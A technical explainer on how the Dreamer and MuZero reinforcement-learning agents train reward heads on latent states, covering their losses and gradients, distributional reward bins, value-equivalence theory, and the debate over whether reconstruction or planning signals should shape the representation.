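# How Dreamer and MuZero agents learn to predict reward from latent states, and what those predictions generalize to

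## How Dreamer and MuZero learn a reward function on latent states

Dreamer and MuZero are two families of reinforcement-learning agents that learn a model of their environment and choose actions by trying them out in that model. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which learned to control simulated bodies from camera images alone. Three more generations of Dreamer have followed. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched the program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

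In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a video frame, takes an action, and receives a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The return from a given step is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. Both DreamerV3 and MuZero on Atari use 0.997, so rewards a few hundred steps away still count. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every situation. The value of a situation is the expected return from there when the agent follows the policy.

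The environment gives rewards only for steps the agent actually takes, but Dreamer and MuZero agents also need rewards for the futures they compare inside a model. Both therefore learn a reward function by training a small network, the reward head, to predict recorded rewards. The agent then uses the predicted rewards for steps in those simulated futures.

The reward head predicts reward from a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarizes the agent's situation. An encoder, itself a neural network, computes this vector by compressing what the agent has observed. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, contains 12,288 numbers, many of which have no bearing on what happens next. Training determines what the entries of the latent state represent. It uses a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors, and the gradient of that loss, which is how much the loss would change for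 a small change in each of the network's weights. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The chain rule carries the gradient backward from an output through every function that contributed to it. So unless something blocks the path, an error in predicted reward changes both the reward head and how the encoder computes the latent state.

### Dreamer

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor, which is the policy. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

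Its latent state has two parts. The recurrent state h is a memory, which a deterministic function computes from the previous latent state and the previous action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The stochastic state zₜ adds information that cannot be predicted from hₜ. It is a set of categorical variables, each sampled from a fixed list of codes. When an observation xₜ is available, the encoder combines it with hₜ and outputs a distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). A sample from q gives the posterior latent state. When there is no observation, a second network, the dynamics predictor, uses only hₜ to output a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ). A sample from p gives the prior latent state.

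Three heads take the pair (hₜ, zₜ) as input. The reward head predicts the reward rₜ, the continuation head predicts whether the episode continues (a flag cₜ, 1 or 0), and the decoder reconstructs the observation xₜ. The reward head predicts the reward for arriving in a state, and it takes no separate action input because the last action was already an input to hₜ.

The complete loss for a training sequence, averaged over draws of z from the encoder, is

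```
L      = Σₜ ( 1.0 · L_pred + 1.0 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep )

L_pred = − log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
L_dyn  = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])
L_rep  = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])
```

L_pred penalizes each head for assigning low probability to what occurred. Its observation term is the reconstruction loss. L_dyn and L_rep both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, to pull q and p together. The stop-gradient operation, sg, makes training treat its argument as a constant, so each loss moves only one of the two distributions. L_dyn moves p toward q, which makes the dynamics predictor more accurate. L_rep moves q toward p at a tenth of the weight, which makes the latent state easier to predict. The max(1, ·) switches a term off once the divergence falls below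 one nat, about 1.44 bits. Without it, training could drive the divergence to zero with a latent state that is trivial to predict because it contains no information.

Gradients from this sum update the encoder, the memory function, the dynamics predictor and the heads together, which is called joint training. The reward and reconstruction terms both have a weight of 1, but the reconstruction term sums errors over thousands of pixel values, while the reward term measures the error in only one number.

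Actor and critic learn on latent states, mostly on ones that no observation has ever produced. Training takes posterior latent states from replayed experience as starting points. From each of them the actor picks an action, f computes the next h, the dynamics predictor draws a prior z, and the reward head outputs a reward; the cycle repeats until there are sixteen states. Such a sequence is an imagined rollout. Its score combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimate of what lies beyond the end. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the paper on DreamerV2, write it as a recursion:

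Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ̂ₜ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, v is the critic, s is the latent state (h and z together), and γ̂ₜ is the discount, which drops toward zero where the model predicts the episode will end. With λ at 0.95, the score depends more on long stretches of predicted reward than on the critic. The critic learns to predict these returns. DreamerV3 also trains it, at a lower weight, on replayed sequences with their recorded rewards. The actor raises the probability of actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions random.

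Dreamer versions differ in how they use predicted reward to train the actor. The first Dreamer differentiated the return through the critic, the reward head and the dynamics back to the action, so the actor's updates depended directly on the reward head's gradient. DreamerV2 kept this method for continuous control but switched to Reinforce for Atari, which uses only the reward head's output and not its gradient. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both. The actor's gradient doesn't update the world model in any version, so the actor can raise its predicted return only by reaching latent states to which the reward head and the critic assign high values.

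### MuZero

MuZero has no decoder. Its model consists of three functions:

```
s⁰      = h(o₁, …, oₜ)       representation
rᵏ, sᵏ  = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)        dynamics
pᵏ, vᵏ  = f(sᵏ)              prediction
```

The representation function is the encoder. It is conventionally written h, which is unrelated to the h used for Dreamer's memory. On Atari, it takes the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, and outputs the latent state s⁰. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. MuZero's reward head is therefore part of the dynamics function, and it predicts the reward for taking an action in a state. The prediction function outputs a value and a policy prior, which is a set of learned action probabilities that the search uses to choose which actions to try first. The model is deterministic, so the same state and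 action always lead to the same next state.

For training, MuZero draws a stretch of stored experience, encodes the observations at its start, and then applies the dynamics function K = 5 times in a row, with the actions that the agent really took. The encoder gets no further observations along the way. This is unrolling. At each step the loss compares the three outputs with their targets:

loss = Σₖ ( reward loss + value loss + policy loss ) + c‖θ‖²

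The last term only keeps the weights θ small. The reward target is the reward recorded k steps later. The policy target is the distribution over actions that the tree search produced at that step. On Atari, the value target is the discounted sum of the next ten recorded rewards plus the search's value estimate for the point after them. The sum in the loss starts at k = 0, but the first reward prediction comes at k = 1 because predicting a reward requires an action.

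Schrittwieser and colleagues omit MuZero's reward loss in board games, where no reward arrives before the end and the game's outcome serves as the value target. Claims about MuZero's reward head therefore apply to Atari and similar settings, not to its results in Go and chess.

No other term constrains the latent state. It does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, and sᵏ is not trained to match the state that the encoder would compute from the real observation k steps later. The design aims for value equivalence, which requires only that the model's values match the environment's.

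To act, MuZero runs a tree search over latent states. The root is the encoded present. A simulation starts there and descends through the tree by choosing, at each node s, the action a that maximizes

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average return found so far behind that action, P is the policy prior, N(s, a) counts earlier visits to the action, N(s) adds these counts up over all actions, and c starts near 1.25 and grows very slowly. An action that the search has rarely tried but the policy prior favors gets a large bonus, which shrinks with every visit. When the descent reaches an action without a node behind it, one call to the dynamics function supplies the reward and the new latent state, and one call to the prediction function supplies that state's value and policy prior. The search then walks back up the path. For every node on it, it computes the discounted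 sum of the predicted rewards below that node plus the discounted value at the end of the path, and averages the result into Q. (It rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, so that games with large scores need no separate tuning.) MuZero repeats this 50 times per move on Atari and 800 times in board games, and then picks its real action in proportion to the visit counts at the root.

The visit counts are also the training target for the policy prior. A wrong reward prediction can therefore change the agent's next move and, through training, which moves later searches examine first.

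### Where the two designs part

Dreamer trains its reward head on posterior latent states, which the encoder computes from the current observation, but during imagined rollouts it applies the head to prior latent states, which are predicted without that observation. The KL terms keep the two kinds of state close but not equal, since both terms have no effect below one nat. As a rollout continues, the memory h also depends increasingly on earlier samples from the prior rather than on encoded observations. Dreamer never trains the head on these rollout states, because imagined steps have no recorded rewards.

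MuZero trains its reward head on unrolled states, the same kind of state that the search feeds to it, so there is no gap between posterior and prior. However, the action sequences differ between training and search. Training unrolls the model for five steps, only along actions that the agent took. The search also tries other actions, can go deeper than five steps, and can continue past the end of a game because it does not treat terminal states differently. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned not to propose actions that never occur in its training data.

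Dreamer also trains its latent state to reconstruct the observation, so the state has to include details even if they have nothing to do with reward. MuZero does not train for reconstruction, so its latent state keeps only details that help to predict reward, value or policy.

Dreamer and MuZero differ in which rewards they use to train their value estimates. Dreamer's critic learns mainly from returns predicted by the reward head. MuZero's value function learns from ten recorded rewards followed by a search estimate, which includes predicted rewards. Errors in the reward head therefore affect Dreamer's values more directly than MuZero's.

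### How an error in predicted reward reaches the encoder

The derivation is simplest for squared error, which is what DreamerV2 uses. Its reward head outputs the mean r̂ of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the negative log-probability of the real reward r under that distribution is ½(r̂ − r)² plus a constant. With a loss weight β, the reward loss at one step is

L = (β/2) (r̂(h, z) − r)²

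and its gradient on the stochastic state is

∂L/∂z = β · (r̂ − r) · ∂r̂/∂z

that is, the loss weight times the prediction error times the slope of the head. One more application of the chain rule multiplies this by ∂z/∂φ, where φ stands for the encoder's weights, and gives the change that the reward loss asks of the encoder.

Suppose z has two entries, and the head is linear with slope 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. The head predicts 0.2, the real reward is 1, and β is 1. The gradient is then −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 on the first entry and 0 on the second, so training pushes the encoder to raise the first entry in similar situations but not to change the second. When the prediction reaches 0.98, the gradient on the first entry shrinks to −0.01.

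The gradient from the reward loss therefore shrinks once the latent state allows a good prediction of reward, so the loss does not go on to make the relevant information clearer, more robust or easier for another head to use. If the reward is noisy, individual errors remain, but at the best achievable prediction these errors and their gradients average to zero. The gradient depends as much on the slope of the head's prediction with respect to the latent state as on the error. A feature that the head currently ignores receives no gradient, however large the error. When the head predicts a single number, the gradient at any given latent state lies along only one direction.

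Dreamer draws z at random from a list of codes, and a random draw has no derivative. DreamerV2 therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which computes sample + probabilities − sg(probabilities), where sg blocks the gradient. The last two terms cancel in value, so the heads receive the sampled code, but only the middle term has a gradient, so the error passes back as if the heads had read the probabilities. The gradient estimate is biased, but it works well enough that DreamerV3 retains it.

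The reward head also takes hₜ as input, and hₜ depends on zₜ₋₁, which depends on the observation one step earlier, and so on back through the training sequence. A mispredicted reward can therefore change how the encoder represents an observation from many steps before, such as the moment when the agent picked up a key. In MuZero, the error at step k likewise passes back through k applications of the dynamics function before it reaches the encoder. Schrittwieser and colleagues scale each loss by 1/K and halve the gradient at the start of every application of the dynamics function, so the gradient from an error five steps ahead is halved five times before it reaches the encoder.

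A stop-gradient blocks this path at a chosen point. If the reward head takes sg(h, z) as input, its output is unchanged and its own weights still receive their full gradient. But the stop-gradient sets ∂L/∂z to zero, so the reward loss no longer trains the encoder or the dynamics. Only other losses shape the latent state, and the head can predict reward only as far as those losses preserve the relevant information.

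Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a similar separation into their agent in *M3*. They first train a tokenizer, which turns observations into sequences of discrete codes, and then train a world model with a reward head on those codes. The reward loss can change the network that processes the codes, but not the information the codes contain.

Reward still influences the latent states even when the reward head's gradient is completely stopped. In MuZero, the value and policy losses still shape the latent states, and both have targets that depend on reward. In Dreamer, the actor is still trained to maximize predicted reward, and its actions affect which observations enter the training data. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to a public implementation, notes that in DreamerV3 the critic's loss on replayed sequences also trains the representation unless the program detaches the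 latent states from that loss. Removing all task-specific gradients therefore requires stopping this one too.

### Predicting a reward as a distribution over bins

Squared error is hard to use across tasks whose rewards differ in scale, such as a game that gives 1 point for a success and one that gives thousands. Its gradient grows in proportion to the error, so when the model predicts 0, a reward of 100 produces a gradient a hundred times larger than a reward of 1 does, and no single learning rate suits both. DreamerV3 deals with this in two ways.

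The symlog function, sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), compresses large numbers of either sign and leaves small ones almost unchanged. It takes 1 to 0.69, 100 to 4.62 and 10,000 to 9.21. Its inverse, symexp, is sign(x) · (exp(|x|) − 1). DreamerV3 applies symlog to observations that come as vectors of numbers. For rewards and values, which can be noisy, it predicts a whole distribution. (The paper's first description of the reward loss names a squared error on symlog values, but its later summary of the method assigns the reward head the distribution.)

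The head outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, and the predicted reward is the average of the bin positions weighted by these probabilities. The bins lie at symexp of an even grid from −20 to 20, so they are close together near zero and exponentially farther apart away from it. PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot*, a public implementation of the scheme, uses 255 bins by default. Training the head requires writing the real reward in the same form. The two-hot encoding does this by splitting all the weight between the two bins on either side of the reward, with more on the nearer one, so that the weighted average equals the reward.

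Take a reward of 1. With 255 bins the grid spacing is 40/254, about 0.1575. Since symlog(1) = 0.693, the reward falls between the fourth grid point above zero, 0.630, and the fifth, 0.787. Symexp turns these into bin positions of 0.877 and 1.198. The weight on the lower bin is the distance from the reward to the upper bin, divided by the gap between the bins:

(1.198 − 1) / (1.198 − 0.877) ≈ 0.62

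A reward of 1 falls between bins at 0.877 and 1.198, which get weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. The other 253 bins get zero. The weighted sum recovers the reward, since 0.62 × 0.877 + 0.38 × 1.198 ≈ 1. A reward of 100 falls between bins at 95.2 and 111.7, with weights of about 0.71 and 0.29.

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target y and the predicted probabilities p. Its gradient on the raw score of each bin is p − y, which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the size of the reward. If the head starts with equal probabilities of 1/255, a reward of 1 gives gradients of −0.61 and −0.38 on the two target bins, and a reward of 100 gives −0.71 and −0.29. The gradients are similar in size even though one reward is 100 times the other. The derivation for squared error still applies, with p − y replacing r̂ − r and the slopes of all the bin scores replacing the single slope. The gradient on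 the latent state still vanishes when p matches y, but it can now act along more than one direction because the head has many outputs.

MuZero does much the same on Atari, with 601 bins at the whole numbers from −300 to 300. It compresses the reward with a function close to a square root, then splits the target between the two nearest bins, so a compressed value of 3.7 becomes 0.3 on the bin at 3 and 0.7 on the bin at 4. Cohen and colleagues keep Dreamer's exponential scale but spread the target over several neighboring bins in a bell curve.

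With exponentially spaced bins, small differences in the random initial weights can produce huge reward predictions. The outermost bins sit at plus and minus exp(20) − 1, roughly 485 million. If all 255 bins have equal probability, the top bin contributes about 1.9 million to the average and the bottom bin cancels it. But if the top bin's probability is one percent higher than the bottom bin's, the predicted reward shifts by about 19,000, in an environment where rewards may never exceed 1. Hafner and colleagues observed that large initial predictions delayed the onset of learning, so they set the output weights of the reward head and the critic to zero. All scores are then equal, positive and negative bins cancel, and the head predicts a reward of 0 everywhere until training changes the weights. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an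 earlier version of the paper, says the weights are set to zero so that the agent "does not hallucinate rewards and values at initialization".

Setting the head's output weights to zero slightly delays the reward loss's effect on the encoder. The head's scores do not depend on the latent state at first, so the slope term in the gradient is zero, and the first update from the reward loss changes the head but not the encoder. The reconstruction and KL terms can train the encoder from the first update.

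### What Dreamer 4 changes

The first three generations of Dreamer train all their components concurrently, while the agent gathers new experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train Dreamer 4 in phases instead. It learns to play Minecraft from a fixed collection of about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training.

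In the first phase, a tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them, and a large transformer learns to predict the next compressed frames from earlier ones and the player's actions. This phase doesn't use reward, and the tokenizer stays frozen afterward.

The researchers add the reward head in the second phase. The recordings came with a log of game events, from which they derived 20 tasks and a sparse reward for each, 1 on success and 0 otherwise. They insert a token into the transformer that specifies the current task, and train a reward head and a policy head on the output at that token. The reward head uses the same two-hot scheme as DreamerV3 and predicts rewards for the current step and the next eight. Half of the training sequences are sampled uniformly from the recordings, and the other half show the player completing one of the tasks, since successes would otherwise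 be rare.

The video-prediction loss continues during this phase, so the reward loss and video loss train the transformer together for a while. But the transformer can already predict video when the reward loss is introduced, and the reward loss does not train the tokenizer. The task token can read the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot read the task token, so naming a task does not change what the model predicts will happen. The video loss is applied only to the even sample because a model trained on a surplus of successes would generate optimistic futures.

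The third phase freezes the transformer and trains only the policy head and a new value head. They learn from rollouts that start from recorded situations and are scored by the reward head. No real reward corrects the reward head during this phase. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap write on the project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that the reward model has accurately learned to identify success in imagined scenarios too. They illustrate this with decoded sequences of the agent practicing two tasks, but give no error rate there.

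## Two views of what should shape the latent state

MuZero and Dreamer reflect different views of which model errors matter, and therefore of whether the latent state should have to reconstruct the observation. The view behind MuZero is that an agent uses its model to choose actions, so the latent state needs to represent only what affects that choice. The view behind Dreamer is that observations should determine what the state represents, and the reward head should predict reward from that state. Both agents have a reward head, but the two views differ on how much its errors, and those of the value and policy predictions, should determine what the encoder keeps.

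### The case for keeping only what planning uses

Older model-based agents typically learned a representation first, then a model of how it changes, then planned with that model. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that such an agent cannot adjust its representation to make planning work better, and that models which reconstruct pixels use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. In a racing game, a model could predict the trees and the crowd almost perfectly but misplace the edge of the road by a few pixels. Its reconstruction loss would be low, but it would be useless for steering. MuZero's training leaves the agent free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

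Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Planning methods based on values use a model for one operation, the Bellman update. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is an action drawn from π and S′ is the state that follows. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to the value function of π. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and therefore its own update T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

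T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and v assigns 5 to both rooms. With γ = 0.9, the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model in which the action always leads to the red room also gives 5.5, so it is value equivalent for this v even though it is wrong about the environment. A second function assigns 4 to the red room and 6 to the blue one. The environment's update is still 5.5, but the model's is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the model is not value equivalent for this function.

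Each added policy or function can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast the set of remaining models shrinks when the rewards are known. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free transition probabilities. If Π contains enough policies to isolate the effect of every action, then k linearly independent functions leave a set of at most 400 − 40k dimensions. Three functions leave at most 280 dimensions, and ten leave only the true probabilities. A model that has to be right for all policies and all functions must therefore match the environment exactly.

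The practical argument concerns agents that lack the capacity to represent the true environment and so must choose from a restricted class of models. Grimm and colleagues prove that even when this class contains a model that is exactly right for Π and V, maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model to observed transitions, can select a different one. This can happen because maximum likelihood counts all errors in predicting those transitions, including errors that don't affect any value the agent will compute.

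Choosing V remains awkward, since too few functions give a useless model and too many leave no freedom. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the choice. They apply the Bellman update k times instead of once and let k grow. The starting function then drops out, and the condition becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model and v_π its value function in the environment. They call this proper value equivalence. Even when Π contains every policy, many models can satisfy it. If the background of an image never affects reward, no value function depends on it, and the model can let the background change in any way at all. Ordinary value equivalence with all functions would not allow this, because some of those functions do depend on the background. In a small gridworld of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues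 sampled a properly value-equivalent model that contained many diagonal moves. The real environment forbids these moves, yet the model gave every policy its correct value.

Their main theorem is that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The condition cannot be weakened in general. If Π leaves out one deterministic policy, the model may assign that policy the wrong value. If that policy is the only optimal one, planning can return a worse policy.

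### How MuZero's loss relates to the theorem

To connect MuZero to this theory, Grimm and colleagues simplify its loss. They drop the policy term and use squared errors in place of cross-entropy:

ℓ(sₜ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ (Vₜ₊ₖ − v(zᵏ))² + (rₜ₊ₖ − r̃(zᵏ))² ]

Here zᵏ is the latent state after k steps of unrolling, r̃ is the predicted reward, and Vₜ₊ₖ is MuZero's value target, which includes n recorded rewards. They then show that

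C · E[ℓ] ≥ ‖ v_π − (T̃_π)ᴷ v_π ‖²

where π is the policy that collected the data. The right-hand side starts from the true value function of π, applies the model's Bellman update K times, and measures how far the function has moved. A properly value-equivalent model doesn't move it at all. So pushing the loss toward zero also pushes the model toward proper value equivalence for π.

The proof splits the error into two parts. The value term at k = 0 limits any error in the learned value function v. The reward terms and the value term at k = K limit any error in the rewards and values the model predicts along the unrolled sequence. The proof needs one smoothness assumption, that the largest value error at any state is less than g times the average error over the states π visits.

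The constant C is large. It equals a(a + K + 2), where a = γᴷ(g + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ) and g is at least 1 because the largest error is never smaller than the average error. With MuZero's Atari settings of γ = 0.997, K = 5 and n = 10, C is at least about 4,760. An average loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the true value function moves by less than about 7. The bound therefore supports the choice of loss but gives little assurance that any particular trained model is accurate.

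The bound also covers only one policy, whereas the planning theorem needs all deterministic ones. This matters because a search is meant to find something better than the policy that collected the data, and the bound does not cover the alternatives the search considers. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out a related problem. Transition dynamics that match the current policy's values depend on that policy, so their training target changes as the policy improves, although the reward model may stay the same.

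Two changes to training partly remedy this. Grimm and colleagues stored past policies with their value functions and required MuZero's model to match those values too, which gave a small but significant improvement on Atari. Farquhar and colleagues instead added a loss that trains the model and the value function to be consistent with each other on imagined sequences, which can include actions the agent never took. They kept the ordinary loss on real data as well, because predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere would satisfy the new loss perfectly.

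Strictly, value equivalence compares models on a given set of states. MuZero also learns the states, which raises the further question of which situations the encoder may map to the same latent state.

### A corridor with one reward

In a simple corridor, an agent walks from cell A to cell B and then to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The encoder receives an image of the current cell and outputs a latent state. Would training let the encoder output the same latent state for A and B?

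Suppose arriving in state A or state B gives a reward of 0, but one state is one step from the goal and the other is two. If the only loss were on immediate reward, predicted from the latent state as in Dreamer, a single latent state could represent both A and B and still predict their rewards perfectly. The agent could then no longer tell which of the two it was in.

MuZero's reward head also takes the action as input, so the immediate reward is enough to separate A from B in this example. Moving forward gives a reward of 0 from A and 1 from B. But the same problem appears one cell earlier. If the corridor has another cell before A, moving forward gives 0 from both that cell and A, so those two can merge.

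Predicting rewards further ahead separates more cells. Suppose a Dreamer-style head has to predict the reward one forward step later, which is 0 from A and 1 from B. If the two cells share a latent state and the dynamics are deterministic, the model must predict the same reward for both. When the cells are equally common, the best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 for each cell. Giving the cells different latent states brings the error to zero.

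Because MuZero unrolls its model for five steps, its reward loss in a longer corridor can separate the five cells nearest the goal from one another and from all the others. The cells six and seven steps away are both followed by five zero rewards, so the reward loss cannot separate them.

The value loss has no such cutoff, since value falls with every step away from the goal. B has value 1 and A has value γ, so with γ = 0.997 they differ by only 0.003. If A and B share a latent state, the best single prediction is 0.9985, and its squared error is about 0.000002, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the error from merging them under the reward loss. A perfect minimizer would still separate the cells, but a real network with noisy value targets might not. Value works better as a coarse signal of distance, since it drops to about 0.74 a hundred steps from the goal.

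The policy loss does not help separate A and B here, because moving forward is the best action everywhere. For the same reason, a proponent of the first view could reply that merging them does no harm. Merging them does harm once the two cells require different actions, and accurate policy targets would then also separate them.

### Predicting the next latent state as well

Training the latent state to predict its own successor separates all the cells without long unrolling. If A and B share a latent state, moving forward sometimes leads to that same state and sometimes to the goal's, and the model cannot predict which. The reward loss separates the goal from B, which in turn separates B from A. The cell before A then differs from A because it leads to A, while A leads to B, and so on back to the start of the corridor, however long it is.

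Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, prove a general version of this result. Let φ be the encoder. They use two losses, one for the error in predicted reward and one for the distance between the real and the predicted distribution over next latent states:

```
L_R = | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |
L_P = W( φP(·|s, a), P̄(·|φ(s), a) )
```

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. If L_R and L_P now stand for the largest such errors over all states and actions, then

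| Q^π(s, a) − Q̄^π(φ(s), a) | ≤ ( L_R + γ K L_P ) / (1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the difference between the true value of an action and its value in the latent model. K limits how much value can change per unit of distance between latent states. At each step, the predicted reward can be off by at most L_R, and the error in the predicted latent state can change the value of what follows by at most K L_P. Adding up these errors over all future steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.997 that factor is 333, so a reward error of 0.01 at every step could produce a value error of about 3.3 even if the dynamics were perfect.

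If both losses are zero, two situations with different values cannot share a latent state. Gelada and colleagues connect this to bisimulation, an older definition of when two states are equivalent for choosing actions. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. In the Atari game Asteroids, the color of the asteroids varies at random and has no effect on play, so two frames that differ only in color are bisimilar, and an encoder can ignore the color without losing any information that matters for play.

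The guarantee depends on K being moderate, meaning that nearby latent states have similar values. Games often violate this. In a deterministic version of Pong, value would jump at the point where a slight move of the paddle decides whether it reaches the ball. The paper also assumes that nearby latent states don't lead to diverging futures, although this assumption is unnecessary if episodes always end after finitely many steps. Gelada and colleagues prove a similar bound for the average error over the states a policy visits. This average is closer to what training can measure, but it can be small despite large errors in states the policy rarely reaches.

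In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) rank these requirements from weakest to strictest. The weakest is only that the latent state determine the optimal value of every action. A self-predictive state must determine the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent state. An observation-predictive state must determine the expected reward and the distribution of the next observation, and the agent must be able to update the state from each new observation. Every observation-predictive state is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive state also determines the optimal values, but neither converse holds in general.

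They also show that an explicit reward loss is sometimes redundant. If a latent state z gives the correct optimal values Q and predicts its successor z′, then the expected reward follows from the two:

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max Q(z′, a′) ]

In the corridor, moving forward is worth γ from A and 1 from B. The formula gives γ − γ × 1 = 0 for A and 1 − 0 = 1 for B, which are the correct rewards. A state with these properties therefore contains the reward information. An agent may still need a reward loss in practice, because the values are only estimates during training.

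### The case for letting observations shape the state

The first argument on the other side is that images give the encoder much more to learn from than rewards do. Each frame contains thousands of pixel values, while the single reward that comes with it is often zero. Hafner and colleagues report that experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft, which is 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second. If only finding the diamond were rewarded, all but one of the 24,000 rewards would be zero.

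Until the agent finds its first diamond, every reward it receives is zero. A reward head and a value function that always output zero are then exactly right, and their losses give the encoder no gradient. The agent may have seen forests, caves and tools for thousands of steps, but an encoder trained only on reward and value gets no training signal to distinguish them. Reconstruction can train the encoder from the first frame. In the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner and colleagues compare this with semi-supervised image classification, where a network learns from many unlabeled images as well as a few labeled ones. The DreamerV3 paper gives a similar reason for the decoder, which is there "to ensure informative representations".

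A second argument is that the agent may later have to predict new rewards. For example, cell B of the corridor might contain a lamp that is sometimes red and sometimes green, with no effect on the reward. A state trained only to predict reward, value and policy can omit the color. If it does, and someone later wants the agent to stop when the lamp is red, a new reward head cannot recover the color from the state, so the encoder has to be retrained. A state that can reconstruct the image still contains the color. Hafner and colleagues suggest that even within a single task, representations not fitted to past rewards may generalize better to new situations. They base this on an experiment in which stopping the reward gradient improved scores in some Atari games but lowered them in somewhat more.

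The mathematics of value equivalence supports the second argument in one respect. For any function v and policy π, the reward function r = v − γP_π v, where P_π v is the expected v of the next state under π, has v as its value function. Every function is therefore the value function of some reward. A model that must give correct values for every possible reward must then give correct updates for every function, and only a perfect model can do this for every policy. A model can ignore parts of the environment because the reward is fixed in advance.

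The third argument is that video is plentiful while recorded rewards are scarce. Dreamer 4 pretrains on video without rewards, and it can even learn from recordings that lack the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours. They measured how closely its predictions matched real frames, on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them. The model reached 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. In a harder test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary world, and the model still reached 76% and 80% in two other worlds that look very different and that appeared in its training only as video without actions.

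These tests measured the accuracy of predicted video, so they are evidence that a model can learn dynamics from unlabeled recordings, but they don't show that a reward head will work in the new worlds. A comparison with Gemma 3, a vision-language model pretrained with far more data and computation, gives more direct evidence that the representations help with acting. A policy that imitated human players did better when built on Dreamer 4's world model than on Gemma 3. Hafner and colleagues conclude that predicting video teaches a model things that are useful for decisions. However, Dreamer 4's transformer had also been trained on the reward loss by then, so the comparison does not isolate what video prediction contributed.

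One objection to reconstruction is that it weights objects by their area rather than their importance. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in Video Pinball, one of the few Atari games where DreamerV2 did worse than the agents they compared it with. The ball is the most important object in the game but occupies a single pixel, and they suspect that it contributed too little to the reconstruction loss for the model to learn to represent it. DreamerV2 also trained its encoder to predict reward, so if they are right, the reward loss was not enough to make the encoder represent the ball either.

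Dreamer has some protection against the opposite problem, irrelevant detail. Its KL loss penalizes information in the latent state that the dynamics cannot predict, such as flickering or random detail. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier world models needed a strong penalty for complex 3D scenes and a weak one for games where single pixels matter, and that DreamerV3's combination of a small penalty and a threshold works for both. But the penalty depends on how predictable a detail is, whether or not it is relevant. An opponent's sudden move, which may decide the game, is penalized more than a cloud that drifts steadily across the screen, which may be useless.

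### Using both signals, or predicting latent states instead of pixels

Dreamer's joint training already combines the two signals. In Ni and colleagues' terms, it trains for reward prediction, latent prediction and reconstruction. A designer who uses both signals still has to decide how much weight to give each.

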